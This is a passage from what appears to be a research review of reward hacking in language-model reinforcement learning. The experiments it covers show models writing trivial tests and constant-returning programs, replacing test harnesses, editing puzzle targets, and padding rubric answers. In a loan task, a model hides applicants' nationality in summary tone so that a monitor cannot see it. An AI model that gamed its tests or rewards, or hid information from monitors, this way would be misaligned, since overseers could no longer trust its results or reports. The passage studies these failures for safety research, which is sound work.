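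The reward did not measure coverage, which is how much of the problem the tests examine. Ten copies of one correct test could get the same rating as ten varied tests. Varied tests were also riskier, because a model that sticks to simple cases gets fewer expected outputs wrong. Each wrong expected output lowered the reward for the rating by only 0.007, but it also made a correct program fail that test, which lowered the reward by another 0.1.

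The length penalty typically subtracted between 0.2 and 1.0 from the reward, which corresponds to programs of 100 to 500 characters, though Farquhar and colleagues call it small. At 500 characters, the penalty was as large as the reward for passing every test.

### From narrow tests to constant answers

At the start of training, the model's tests were usually correct but somewhat narrow, and its programs contained obvious mistakes. For example, a program meant to return the smaller of two numbers returned the larger one.

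After 300 to 400 updates, the programs were much better. For a problem that required capitalising the first and last letter of each word in a string, the model wrote a correct program that could handle several words. But nine of its ten tests contained a single word, and the tenth was an empty string. A second model, trained on the same rewards with the MONA method described below, wrote tests that included whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces. Both sets of tests contained errors, such as "Pandas" where the correct answer was "PandaS".

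Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the narrower tests may have been an early sign of the exploit, before it was clearly visible in the training curves. One pair of examples is weak evidence by itself, but the researchers describe the narrower tests as a tendency at this stage.

By about 500 updates, the exploit was obvious. The model typically wrote one trivial test ten times, then an incorrect program that passed it. For a problem about sorting a list, the test was the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA model used Python's built-in sorting function.

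Later in training, the model switched to a more consistent strategy of repeating one test ten times and writing a program that returned a constant. This works on almost any problem because the model only needs one input whose correct output it knows. Almost every problem in the training set could therefore reinforce the strategy, as with the general exploits from the previous section.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds and plotted the averages. Ordinary training reached a higher observed reward than MONA but did badly on the held-out reference tests, where MONA did much better. The ordinary runs show part of the pattern expected when partial credit leads to a larger exploit. To see the rest, the researchers would have to plot how often programs passed all ten tests and check whether that rate rose later than the average fraction of tests passed.

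### Which part of the reward reinforced each change

The narrower tests raised the reward mainly by increasing the fraction passed. Ordinary training reinforces the first turn according to the reward for the whole attempt, so tests that are easier to pass become more common even though the model wrote them before the program. These tests do not lower the rating as long as they are correct.

To illustrate how much partial credit could matter at this stage, suppose that the program passes each ordinary test with probability 0.5 and each simplified test with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The table shows what the model gains by simplifying one more of its ten tests.

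| Tests already simplified | Gain in expected fraction passed | Gain in chance of passing all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.027 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.155 |

Partial credit matters most at the start, when its gain is about 50 times that of a pass/fail reward. From the eighth simplification on, the pass/fail reward gives the larger gain.

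The same calculation works for other probabilities. If simplifying a test raises the chance of passing it by d, the expected fraction of tests passed rises by d/10, and the chance of passing all ten rises by d times the probability that the program passes the other nine. Simplifying the test therefore raises the expected reward more under pass/fail than under partial credit whenever the program has more than a 1 in 10 chance of passing the other nine. If all the tests are equally hard, this happens once the program passes each one more than about 77% of the time. For example, if simplifying the first test raises its pass probability from 0.95 to 0.99 and the others stay at 0.95, the gain is 0.025 under pass/fail and only 0.004 under partial credit. So partial credit should encourage this exploit mainly on problems that the model solves badly.

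The example makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the tests are independent, but a real program tends to pass or fail many tests together. Suppose a wrong program passes every simplified test and fails every ordinary one. Under a pass/fail reward, the model then gets no reward for simplifying nine of the ten tests, and gets the full reward only when it simplifies the tenth as well. Partial credit matters more in this case because it rewards each simplified test.

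The other assumption is that the model simplifies one test at a time, but it writes all ten in a single reply and could simplify them all at once. In the original example, doing so raises the expected fraction of tests passed from 0.5 to 0.9 and the chance of passing all ten from 0.001 to 0.35. Both are large gains, so a pass/fail reward could also teach the exploit quickly if the model sometimes wrote ten easy tests by chance. The capitalisation tests, which were narrow but still varied, suggest that the change was more gradual.

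Repeating one test ten times made the test-based part of the reward effectively pass/fail, because a program passes either all ten copies or none. This had happened on many problems by about 500 updates, yet training continued to strengthen the exploit. If partial credit was necessary, it was necessary only before this point.

Once a program passes every test, the only way to raise its score further is to make it shorter. In the sorting example, returning the list unchanged instead of sorting it saves eight characters, which is worth 0.016. The gain is much larger on problems that need longer solutions. An honest solution of 250 characters earns 1 for passing all the tests and loses 0.5 for its length, while a program that returns its input takes about 34 characters and loses only 0.07. Ordinary training would therefore favour the exploit even if the model could solve every problem honestly.

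The length penalty also influenced which exploit the model learned. In some cases, Farquhar and colleagues saw the single-step hack of hard-coding a separate answer for each test, but these programs were so long that the length penalty outweighed the reward. When the setup step makes all ten tests the same, the model needs to hard-code only one answer, so the program is very short and the penalty is small.

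### How MONA blocked the exploit

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In this task, ordinary training reinforces the tests according to

reward for the tests + reward for the program,

while MONA uses only the reward for the tests. Both methods reinforce the program according to its own reward. To implement MONA, Farquhar and colleagues split each rollout into separate one-turn episodes and then applied the usual policy gradient update. They gave exactly the same rewards in both cases, so the comparison isolates whether a later reward can reinforce an earlier turn.

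This kind of training encourages a model to prepare for later turns only if the immediate reward favors doing so. "Non-myopic approval" provides that encouragement by having an overseer judge how useful an action is likely to be later and reward it straight away. In this experiment, the rating of the tests served as the approval, since valid and correct tests should generally help the model write a good program.

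MONA removes the extra reward that easy tests earn through the program, but it does not penalise them, because an easy set of tests and a thorough one can get the same rating. The MONA models tried easy tests during training, but this did not become a habit. Their tests remained varied enough that a constant answer would usually fail, so the best way to earn reward in the second turn was to solve the problem.

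The same partial credit thus led to an exploit under one training method and to better programs under the other. Partial credit alone was not enough for this exploit, because the training algorithm also had to pass the program's score back to the tests. Chen and colleagues' method would also have kept the score from reaching the tests.

The rating gives direct credit for an intermediate step, like the reward of 1/k for each step in the theory section. MONA kept this credit, and the exploit did not appear. The setup step led to more reward because of the program's score in the second turn. The experiment therefore fits better with the idea that a graded final score can reinforce a setup step than with the idea that direct credit for each step builds up an exploit.

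MONA works only if the approval does not reflect everything that happens later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the future reward under the best possible strategy, MONA learns that strategy too, and when the reward has a loophole, that strategy may be an exploit. An overseer who accurately predicted the program's score would rate easy tests highly, which would bring the exploit back. In the paper's loan experiment, basing approval on simulated outcomes restored a multi-step exploit.

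MONA usually gets less observed reward than ordinary training, can miss good strategies that the overseer does not foresee, and does not address single-step exploits. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

### Later work on models that write tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the test-writing experiment. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the published gridworld data to confirm the contrast between ordinary training and MONA, but did not cover the coding task. Farquhar and colleagues released code only for the gridworld, and some details of their language-model training are proprietary.

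Other groups have trained models to write both code and tests, and one result casts doubt on MONA's rating. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, trained two separate models, one to write programs and the other to write tests for them. The reward for the test writer was

α × validity + (1 − α) × difficulty,

where validity was the fraction of tests that ran, had a correct expected output and did not repeat another test. Difficulty was higher when the programs failed more of the tests. When α was 1, so that only validity counted, the test writer converged on trivial tests and the other model's reward became inflated.

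This is close to the reward that MONA gives for tests. The test writer gained nothing from the programs' success, so MONA would not have prevented the problem. Trivial tests were probably the safest way to get the expected outputs right. The MONA models may have avoided this because their problems were easier, so they could write varied tests without many mistakes. Wang and colleagues also used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so would have enlarged small differences in validity. Either way, a rating based only on validity and correctness may fail in other tasks, even if no later reward reaches the test writer.

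With α = 0.5, the test writer produced harder tests. The smallest program-writing model, still rewarded for the fraction of tests it passed, then averaged 56.95% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 56.23% when trained on human-written tests. So partial credit on model-written tests need not lead to an exploit if the test writer is rewarded for finding faults.

Wang and colleagues used two models because they expect a single model that can see its own code to write easy tests for it. They did not test this directly, and their single-model baseline hid the code from the test writer as a precaution. But in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote its tests before any code existed and still learned the exploit. Hiding the code is therefore not enough to prevent the exploit if the program's score also reinforces the tests.

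Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, trained one model to write both programs and tests, but scored its programs on ground-truth tests that it had not written. They also changed the reward for writing tests. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and tests that better separated good programs from bad received a higher reward. A test that every program passed received no reward, which removed the incentive to write trivial tests.

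They measured the quality of each program by the fraction of ground-truth tests it passed. They argue that a pass/fail measure would be nearly useless early in training, because if no program passes every ground-truth test, all the programs count as equally bad and the model's tests can't be rewarded for telling them apart. With a graded measure, a test could earn a reward for distinguishing a program that passes 6 of 7 ground-truth tests from one that passes 2. Partial credit has the same advantage in the ten-test example, but here it helps the model learn to write better tests.

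In practice, the effect was modest. With a pass/fail measure of quality, the average score on five coding benchmarks fell from 35.94% to 34.75%. Two independent runs of the full method differed by 0.61 points, so a 1.19-point drop in a single comparison is only weak evidence.

In another run, Nunez and Najafirad gave a test a reward of 1 if every correct program passed it and 0 otherwise. They call this a "pass-rate" reward, but it is pass/fail. A trivial test with a correct answer always earns the maximum, so removing partial credit from the test writer's reward does not remove the incentive to write trivial tests. The average coding score fell to 33.91%. The paper reports only coding scores for this run, so it is unclear how far the tests deteriorated.

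A developer can also finish training a test writer before using its tests to train another model. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the tests used to reward a separate 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model improved about as much as it did with ground-truth tests. It had no influence over the tests, so it could not learn to make them easier.

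### Would a pass/fail reward have prevented it?

The test-writing experiment compares ordinary training with MONA, and both used the same partial credit. It did not include a run with pass/fail rewards, so it cannot show whether partial credit made the exploit appear sooner or was necessary for it to appear.

Partial credit may not have been necessary for the model to learn the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and asked for an incorrect solution, because Gemini already solved such problems well and they wanted to leave room for improvement. This prompt probably made partial credit more important by lowering the initial pass rate. But they report that ordinary training without the prompt also produced the exploit. A competent model should already pass most of its own tests, and a pass/fail reward can then favour easier tests at least as strongly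 as partial credit does.

How often the model tries the exploit also matters. In early versions of the task, the model very rarely attempted any reward hacking, and ordinary training led to honest behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to adjust their environments considerably to make reward hacking easy to observe. The experiment therefore shows that the exploit can develop under these conditions, but not how common it would be in ordinary coding tasks.

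The exploit also has only two steps, so partial credit may have saved little time. If the exploit in the theory section's toy example has two steps instead of four, independent credit for each step makes learning only about 5 times faster. That figure does not describe this experiment, but it shows why a two-step result is weak evidence about longer exploits.

The obvious next experiment would replace the fraction passed with a reward of 1 for passing all ten tests and 0 otherwise, but the length penalty would complicate the comparison. If few programs passed all ten tests at first, most attempts would differ mainly in program length, and training would favour very short programs. The model might then learn to return a constant before it learned to write easy tests, and such programs could pass only if the tests were easy. A pass/fail reward could therefore lead to the same exploit with the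 steps in the opposite order. To separate the effects, researchers would need to run both rewards with and without the length penalty, and record when the tests become narrower and when the programs stop solving the problem.

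## Exploits learned without partial credit

Nobody seems to have run the test-writing experiment with a pass/fail reward, but models have learned other exploits from rewards that gave no credit for a half-finished exploit. These cases are evidence against the strong claim that partial credit is necessary. They are weaker evidence on whether partial credit speeds up learning, because none of the experiments repeats the same exploit with partial credit added.

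Few of the rewards are purely pass/fail. For the four experiments with the clearest descriptions, they were:

| Task | Main reward | Other rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan decisions | +1 if correct, −1 if wrong | 0 to −1 for references to nationality |
| Boxes and a camera | +1 for each box in the hole | −0.01 per step |
| Coding with replaceable tests | 3 if the tests accept the program, otherwise 0 | 0.5 for correct formatting |
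| Arithmetic puzzles with editable files | 1 if the test accepts the answer, otherwise 0 | A formatting reward |

None of the other rewards favours a step of the exploit. In the camera task, a single box earns half as much as the exploit, but the setup step earns nothing.

### Nationality hidden in a loan summary

In their Loan Application experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge invented loan applications in two turns. The model first read each application and summarised the relevant factors. It then saw only its own summary and answered "accept" or "reject".

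By design, every applicant who should be accepted was Welsh and every applicant who should be rejected was English, so nationality alone revealed the correct decision. Accepting applicants whose income exceeded their expenses and rejecting the rest was correct in only 70% of cases. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average a reward of at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. A frozen copy of Gemini subtracted up to 1 from the reward for references to nationality in each summary.

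Ordinary training raised the model's score above 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the summary described these finances favourably. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality, to English, the summary included a warning that the applicant had very little disposable income. Other negative summaries emphasised missing information, such as the applicant's credit history. When the researchers switched the nationalities but kept the correct answers, the model's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA models' scores stayed at about 0.4, and the switch did not affect them.

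To find out how far the exploit depended on both turns, Farquhar and colleagues gave the same summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and let it decide. They define the learned decision advantage as

(trained model's reward − untrained copy's reward) / trained model's reward.

If the trained model averages 0.8 and the untrained copy averages 0.6, the advantage is 25%. When the advantage is low, the summary accounts for most of the trained model's score, because the untrained copy makes nearly the same decisions after reading it. A high advantage means that the model also had to learn something about the second turn.

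The advantage was low early in ordinary training and rose gradually to about 50%. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the model first exploited the decision-maker's existing habits, since any reader is more likely to reject an applicant after a negative summary. Later it learned signals that it could read better than the untrained copy. The measure alone does not identify an exploit, because the MONA models also reached about 50% with neutral summaries by learning to make better decisions. Some of the rise under ordinary training may have the same cause. But honest decisions can't average more than 0.4, so the final strategy still relied on nationality.

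A reward of +1 or −1 was enough to reinforce the early strategy, because a slightly warmer summary for a Welsh applicant made a correct decision more likely. Correct decisions were also never rare, since a random guess between two answers is right half the time. Once the early strategy had put some information about nationality into the summaries, the model could learn to read it more accurately in the second turn.

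A variant of MONA supports this account. Farquhar and colleagues rewarded each summary according to the decision a frozen model made from it, so the model in training could not coordinate with a later turn of its own. The trained model still learned to express nationality through tone.

Farquhar and colleagues also accidentally ran an experiment with the sign of the monitor's score flipped, so that the model earned up to 1 extra for discussing nationality openly. An open mention would also have made the decision easy, bringing the total reward to as much as 2. The model still did not mention nationality and used tone as before. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before training. The result is notable for the claim about partial credit, although it comes from a single mistake. The model learned to use tone without direct credit because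 its ordinary summaries already varied in tone, but it did not learn the easier step of mentioning nationality, which earned direct credit but which it hardly ever tried.

### Blocking a camera for no immediate reward

In Camera Dropbox, the setup step itself reduces the agent's reward. The agent moves around a small grid and is meant to push one box into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's line of sight with a box, the episode continues after the first box goes into the hole, and the agent can earn another +1 for a second.

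Suppose the honest solution takes 10 steps and the exploit takes 25. The honest solution earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the exploit earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. But until the second box goes in, the detour to block the camera only reduces the reward. Farquhar and colleagues trained a small neural network with PPO, a policy gradient method that also learns to estimate future reward. Over ten trials, ordinary training converged to the exploit.

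The exploit was probably easy to find by chance. Most of their experiments used a 4 × 4 grid in which the two boxes start in the four central cells, which allows at most 84 starting positions. From some of these, a single push puts a box in front of the camera. A box can reach the corner only along the bottom row or the left-hand column, so an agent learning the honest task will sometimes block the camera by accident. If it then happens to push the other box into the corner first, the episode continues and the agent can earn a second reward. After that, PPO's estimates of future reward should rise for positions with a blocked camera, and training can reinforce the moves that lead there.

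Farquhar and colleagues also varied the length of the exploit by using four semi-translucent boxes and requiring one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes were needed, the further ahead the agent had to plan before it used the exploit.

It would be easy to read this as evidence that longer exploits take longer to learn, but these runs used value iteration, which calculates the best plan exactly. It works backwards with the rule

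V_t(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + V_(t+1)(s′)],

where s′ is the position that follows from action a. Applying the rule M times gives the best plan for M steps. The calculation covers every action in every position, so it can't miss an exploit because the right moves are rare. The comparison therefore shows how much foresight each exploit needs, but not how many attempts a learner would need to discover it. PPO runs with one, two and three blocking boxes, each with and without a small reward for placing a blocking box, would test the claim about partial credit quite directly.

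Farquhar and colleagues also report an environment in which agents did not learn the expected exploit. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and earned the difference between their limit and the price they paid, so each auction gave its own graded reward. By agreeing in advance who would win, they could have bought everything for almost nothing. During training, the agents tried several ways of signalling their limits, which sharply increased their rewards, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the training setup, which had to update two agents over much longer episodes. Agents can therefore find a profitable multi-step exploit without learning to use it consistently, even when the reward is graded.

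### Replacing the tests

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* includes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B learned to cheat, even though a program can take an enormous number of forms, while a grid has few possible moves and a loan decision has two possible answers. A flaw in the environment let the model's code replace the procedure that ran the tests, so an incorrect program could pass. The prompt named the procedure but did not mention the flaw.

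In the first experiments with this environment, the untrained model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. GRPO training on medium and hard LeetCode problems made cheating common in every run, usually within 80 to 100 updates. Afterwards, the models cheated in about 79% of answers to evaluation problems with the same flaw. In another 14%, they replaced the tests even though their programs were correct. Models trained without the flaw cheated in about 0% of answers.

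Each update used 256 answers. At the starting rate, an attempt to cheat would appear about once every four updates, or 18 times in 80. A cheat that is the only success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, so a few such cases could have a large effect. This fits the earlier Fortran result, where pass/fail training also started from a success rate of 0.09%.

The exploit has two parts: replacing the test procedure and making the replacement lenient. The model writes both in a single reply, so the exploit is single-step by Farquhar and colleagues' definition. But the first part can spread without outright cheating, because replacing the tests does no harm when the program is correct. When the program is wrong, a lenient replacement lets it pass. During training, correct answers with replaced tests became more common along with the cheating. In some runs, these correct answers later declined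 as the model stopped solving the problems.

Replacing the tests became more common even when the researchers used the true tests to remove every successful cheat from the updates. The final models cheated in 0.9% of answers. A selection effect may explain this. With the successful cheats gone, the remaining answers that pass a lenient replacement test are all correct, so they score above average and training reinforces the replacement along with the program. When the researchers penalized the cheats instead of removing them, the rate stayed at about 0%.

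An exploit can be worth learning even if it usually fails. In one run, a monitor with 90% accuracy flagged cheats. A flagged cheat lost its reward of 3 and kept only the 0.5 for formatting, while an undetected cheat earned 3.5. The average reward for cheating was therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer. Cheating became common even though the monitor caught most of it.

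Experiments in the same environment showed that including easier problems can reduce cheating. This may be because honest passes lower the advantage GRPO gives a cheat. If one cheat and eight honest programs pass in a group of 16, the cheat's advantage is only 0.9, compared with 3.9 if it alone passes. A mix of easy and hard tasks may help a model learn an exploit in stages, as discussed earlier, but only if part of the exploit is enough on some tasks. Here the whole exploit takes the same effort on every problem, so easy problems mainly add honest programs that pass.

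### Exploits that training hardly found

Rare exploits do not always spread like this. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the AI research group EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking on purpose. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. Some exploits were trivial, and others were hard even for the best open coding models of the time. The problem descriptions contained clues that a model could in principle use to work out the flaw.

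EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It tried single-turn training, multi-turn training with feedback, and different exploit mixtures and training settings. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the flawed checker's reward and a secure checker's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even that gap overstates the cheating, because some honest but buggy programs also passed the flawed checkers.

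EleutherAI does not say exactly how it scored failed programs, so we can't tell from the experiment whether partial credit would have helped. In the previous environment, a single flaw worked on every problem, so every cheat reinforced the same behaviour. This environment spreads 26 types of flaw over 750 problems, so each type covers only about 29 problems on average. A success with one type helps with the others only if the model learns a general habit of looking for flaws.

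Qwen models seem to form this habit less readily than some others. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types, then tested them on the other 13 types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the flaw in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%. Qwen's low rate of unprompted attempts matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model tries, even if the model is capable of more.

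The outcome of training with a pass/fail reward depends on more than the starting rate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses a checker that accepts both correct and hacked answers. Because answers share features, suppressing the rejected ones can also make hacked answers more or less likely. In the paper's simulations, the features of the rejected answers could change whether and when hacking took over, even when the initial acceptance rate and the initial share of hacked answers were the same. Two models that cheat equally often before training may therefore behave differently afterwards.

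### Examples that seed an exploit

A model may also try an exploit because it has seen examples of it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model received one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returned edited versions of both, so it could solve the puzzle, change the puzzle or change the test. The reward was 1 if the answer passed the returned test and 0 otherwise, plus a formatting reward.

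Of eight open models, only two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated in about 60% of its answers after training, always by changing the target. In one example with a target of 57, the model tried to reach it with three expressions, which came to 29, 163 and 175. It kept the last one, wrongly calling it the closest, and changed the target to 175. The exploit added only one small edit at the end of what the model already did when trying to solve the puzzle, which may explain how such a small model found it without help.

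The other six models learned to solve more puzzles honestly. Khalifa and colleagues then gave these six an ordinary round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and trained the models on the 15,599 that passed the test. O4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the cheats also passed the test, so about 1.2% of the training examples (some 190) contained cheating.

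The fine-tuned models still cheated in nearly 0% of answers at first, but during reinforcement learning the rate rose to 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of answers. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with this model, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Both runs used the same reward, so the difference came from the examples.

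Even after the same preparation, Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, and the cheating rates of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. Higher shares generally led to earlier cheating. With a share of 5%, or 100 examples, Llama 3.2 3B ended up cheating in about 80% of answers. The same model had ended below 20% after training on a larger dataset with more cheating examples. The share of cheating examples therefore seems to matter more than their number, at least for this model.

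The examples also influenced which exploit a model learned. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always changed the test, as o4-mini had done in some of the examples, and almost never changed the target. Partial credit could not easily have had this effect, because it rewards steps only after the model has tried them.

As one countermeasure, Khalifa and colleagues deliberately gave the exploit partial credit. They reduced the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 and kept the reward for an honest solution at 1. Cheating by the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell below 20% in all three cases, and the lower rewards worked better. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so it can discourage cheating even when a cheat earns 0.75 and a failure earns 0. If half of a group solves the puzzle honestly and the other half cheats, each honest answer gets an advantage of +1 and each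 cheat gets −1. If both earned a reward of 1, the group would produce no update. Partial credit for an exploit can therefore help remove it if the model also finds honest solutions that earn more.

The cheating that models learned on the puzzles carried over to other code. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and measured the share of cheats among answers that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this share rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning on the puzzles. On HumanEval, the models cheated by hard-coding answers to the visible tests instead of changing the test. Learning an easy exploit in one environment may therefore lead a model to its first attempts at a different exploit elsewhere, which is another way to learn in stages without partial credit.

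### Shortcuts and searches in long attempts

Most of the language-model experiments above had only one or two turns. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) reports an exploit in a longer task, in which an agent clicks through the screens of a simulated app to reach a target screen. The stated reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. At every turn, the agent can click or declare the task complete. In one version of the training, the agent learned to declare the task complete too early. Its outputs became much shorter while its reward rose quickly. The researchers fixed this by training mainly on clicks, but they do not report how often the exploit occurred.

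This is weak evidence. The reward in that run may have differed from the stated one, since stopping early should have earned nothing if only arrival was rewarded. The exploit also consists of a single action, and the agent had only two kinds of action to choose from, so it hardly had to search.

Long attempts can make more complicated exploits easier to find, because a model can search for them within a single attempt. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives an example without any training, in which five models played a series of games and could remember the earlier ones. Two of the models never cheated in this setting. The other three, with 20 runs each, often won and lost several games before they found the exploit, and then used it almost every time.

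Suppose a model finds an exploit in 1 game in 1,000, independently of the earlier games. It then has about a 2% chance of finding the exploit in a run of 20 games. The chance is higher if the model learns from its failures during the run. A pass/fail reward at the end of such a run can reinforce the search for the exploit as well as the exploit itself, so the model may become better at finding exploits it has not seen before.

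## Rubric points and scores for single steps

Some tasks, such as giving medical advice or explaining a scientific result, have no test that a program can run. For these tasks, developers often use a rubric. A second model judges the response on each criterion, and a formula combines its decisions into one reward. For mathematics and code, developers can also use a process reward, which scores each step of the model's reasoning.

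Rubric points and scores for single steps give more detailed partial credit than a pass rate does, so they offer more chances to reward part of an exploit. The reward formula largely determines which parts earn credit.

### Sums, means, minimums and all-or-nothing rules

The usual rubric formula is a weighted average. In the notation of *Rubric Dropout* (2026), it is

reward = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K),

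where s_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the criterion's weight. A process reward may use the sum of the step scores, their mean or the lowest score. It may also require every step to reach a pass mark.

Suppose a solution has three steps, which score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the pass mark is 0.5. The table shows how much the reward changes if the model alters the solution.

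| Change | Sum | Mean | Minimum | All steps must pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a needless step that scores 0.9 | +0.90 | +0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the middle step to 0.9 | +0.30 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the weakest step to 0.4 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Raise the weakest step to 0.6 | +0.40 | +0.13 | +0.40 | +1 |
| Merge everything into one step that scores 0.9 | −0.80 | +0.33 | +0.70 | +1 |

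Under the sum, adding the needless step raises the reward most. Under the other three rules, no change raises it more than merging the steps, provided that the scorer overlooks the error in the longer step. Both tricks change the number of steps, which the model usually decides when it is trained with a process reward. Neither works on a rubric, because its list of criteria is fixed.

With a sum or a mean, each part of an exploit also earns credit as soon as it appears, if the scorer rates it favorably. With a minimum, only improving the weakest part earns credit. Requiring every step to pass amounts to a pass/fail reward.

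A developer can also group criteria and give a group's credit only when all its criteria are met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training, derives how this changes the incentive to meet each criterion. Under a weighted average, the expected reward rises with the probability of meeting a criterion at a rate equal to that criterion's share of the total weight. With groups, if the criteria are independent, the rate is the whole group's share times the probability that the group's other criteria are all met.

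For example, suppose four criteria each carry 10% of the weight. Scored separately, each has a slope of 0.1. If they are grouped, each slope is 0.4 × 0.1³ = 0.0004 when the model meets each of the other three 10% of the time, and 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.29 when it meets each of them 90% of the time. Grouping therefore makes the first parts of a behaviour much harder to learn and the last part easier, as the pass/fail reward does in the theory section.

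### Easy points in place of the important one

The experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* come close to directly comparing these formulas. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each case, similar to those in the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

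With a weighted average, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. A model could therefore leave out the important decision, mention one more medical term and still get a higher reward.

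They then changed the formula:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted average of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten all-or-nothing groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, each with four levels of credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
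| Everything rewritten as one all-or-nothing group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The reward in the last row is effectively pass/fail. It did better on both measures than separate points, even though about two thirds of its groups of rollouts received identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. This isn't a clean test of partial credit, because the rewriting also added clauses that cancel the credit for a group of criteria if the response has faults such as delaying urgent care. Giving four levels of credit per group of criteria also worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The problem seems to come more from letting the model earn each criterion separately than from partial credit itself.

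Changing the weights of the criteria did not help (25.3 for appropriateness), nor did halving the maximum answer length (27.1). With separate points, appropriateness fell by 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

Weights and groupings seem to matter less when a rubric is used only to grade finished answers. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's decisions fixed and found no consistent benefit from different weights or a hierarchy. This is compatible with the training results, because a finished answer doesn't change in response to the scoring formula.

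The medical model learned to collect easy points and mostly earned only partial credit. Nothing suggests that these points led to a way of earning full credit. Much of the damage came early. In a set of repeated runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 updates.

### Judges that accept half a criterion

An all-or-nothing rule works only if the judge applies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models then checked the results.

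Every 25 updates, they looked at the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit since the last check. Their exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge during training | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

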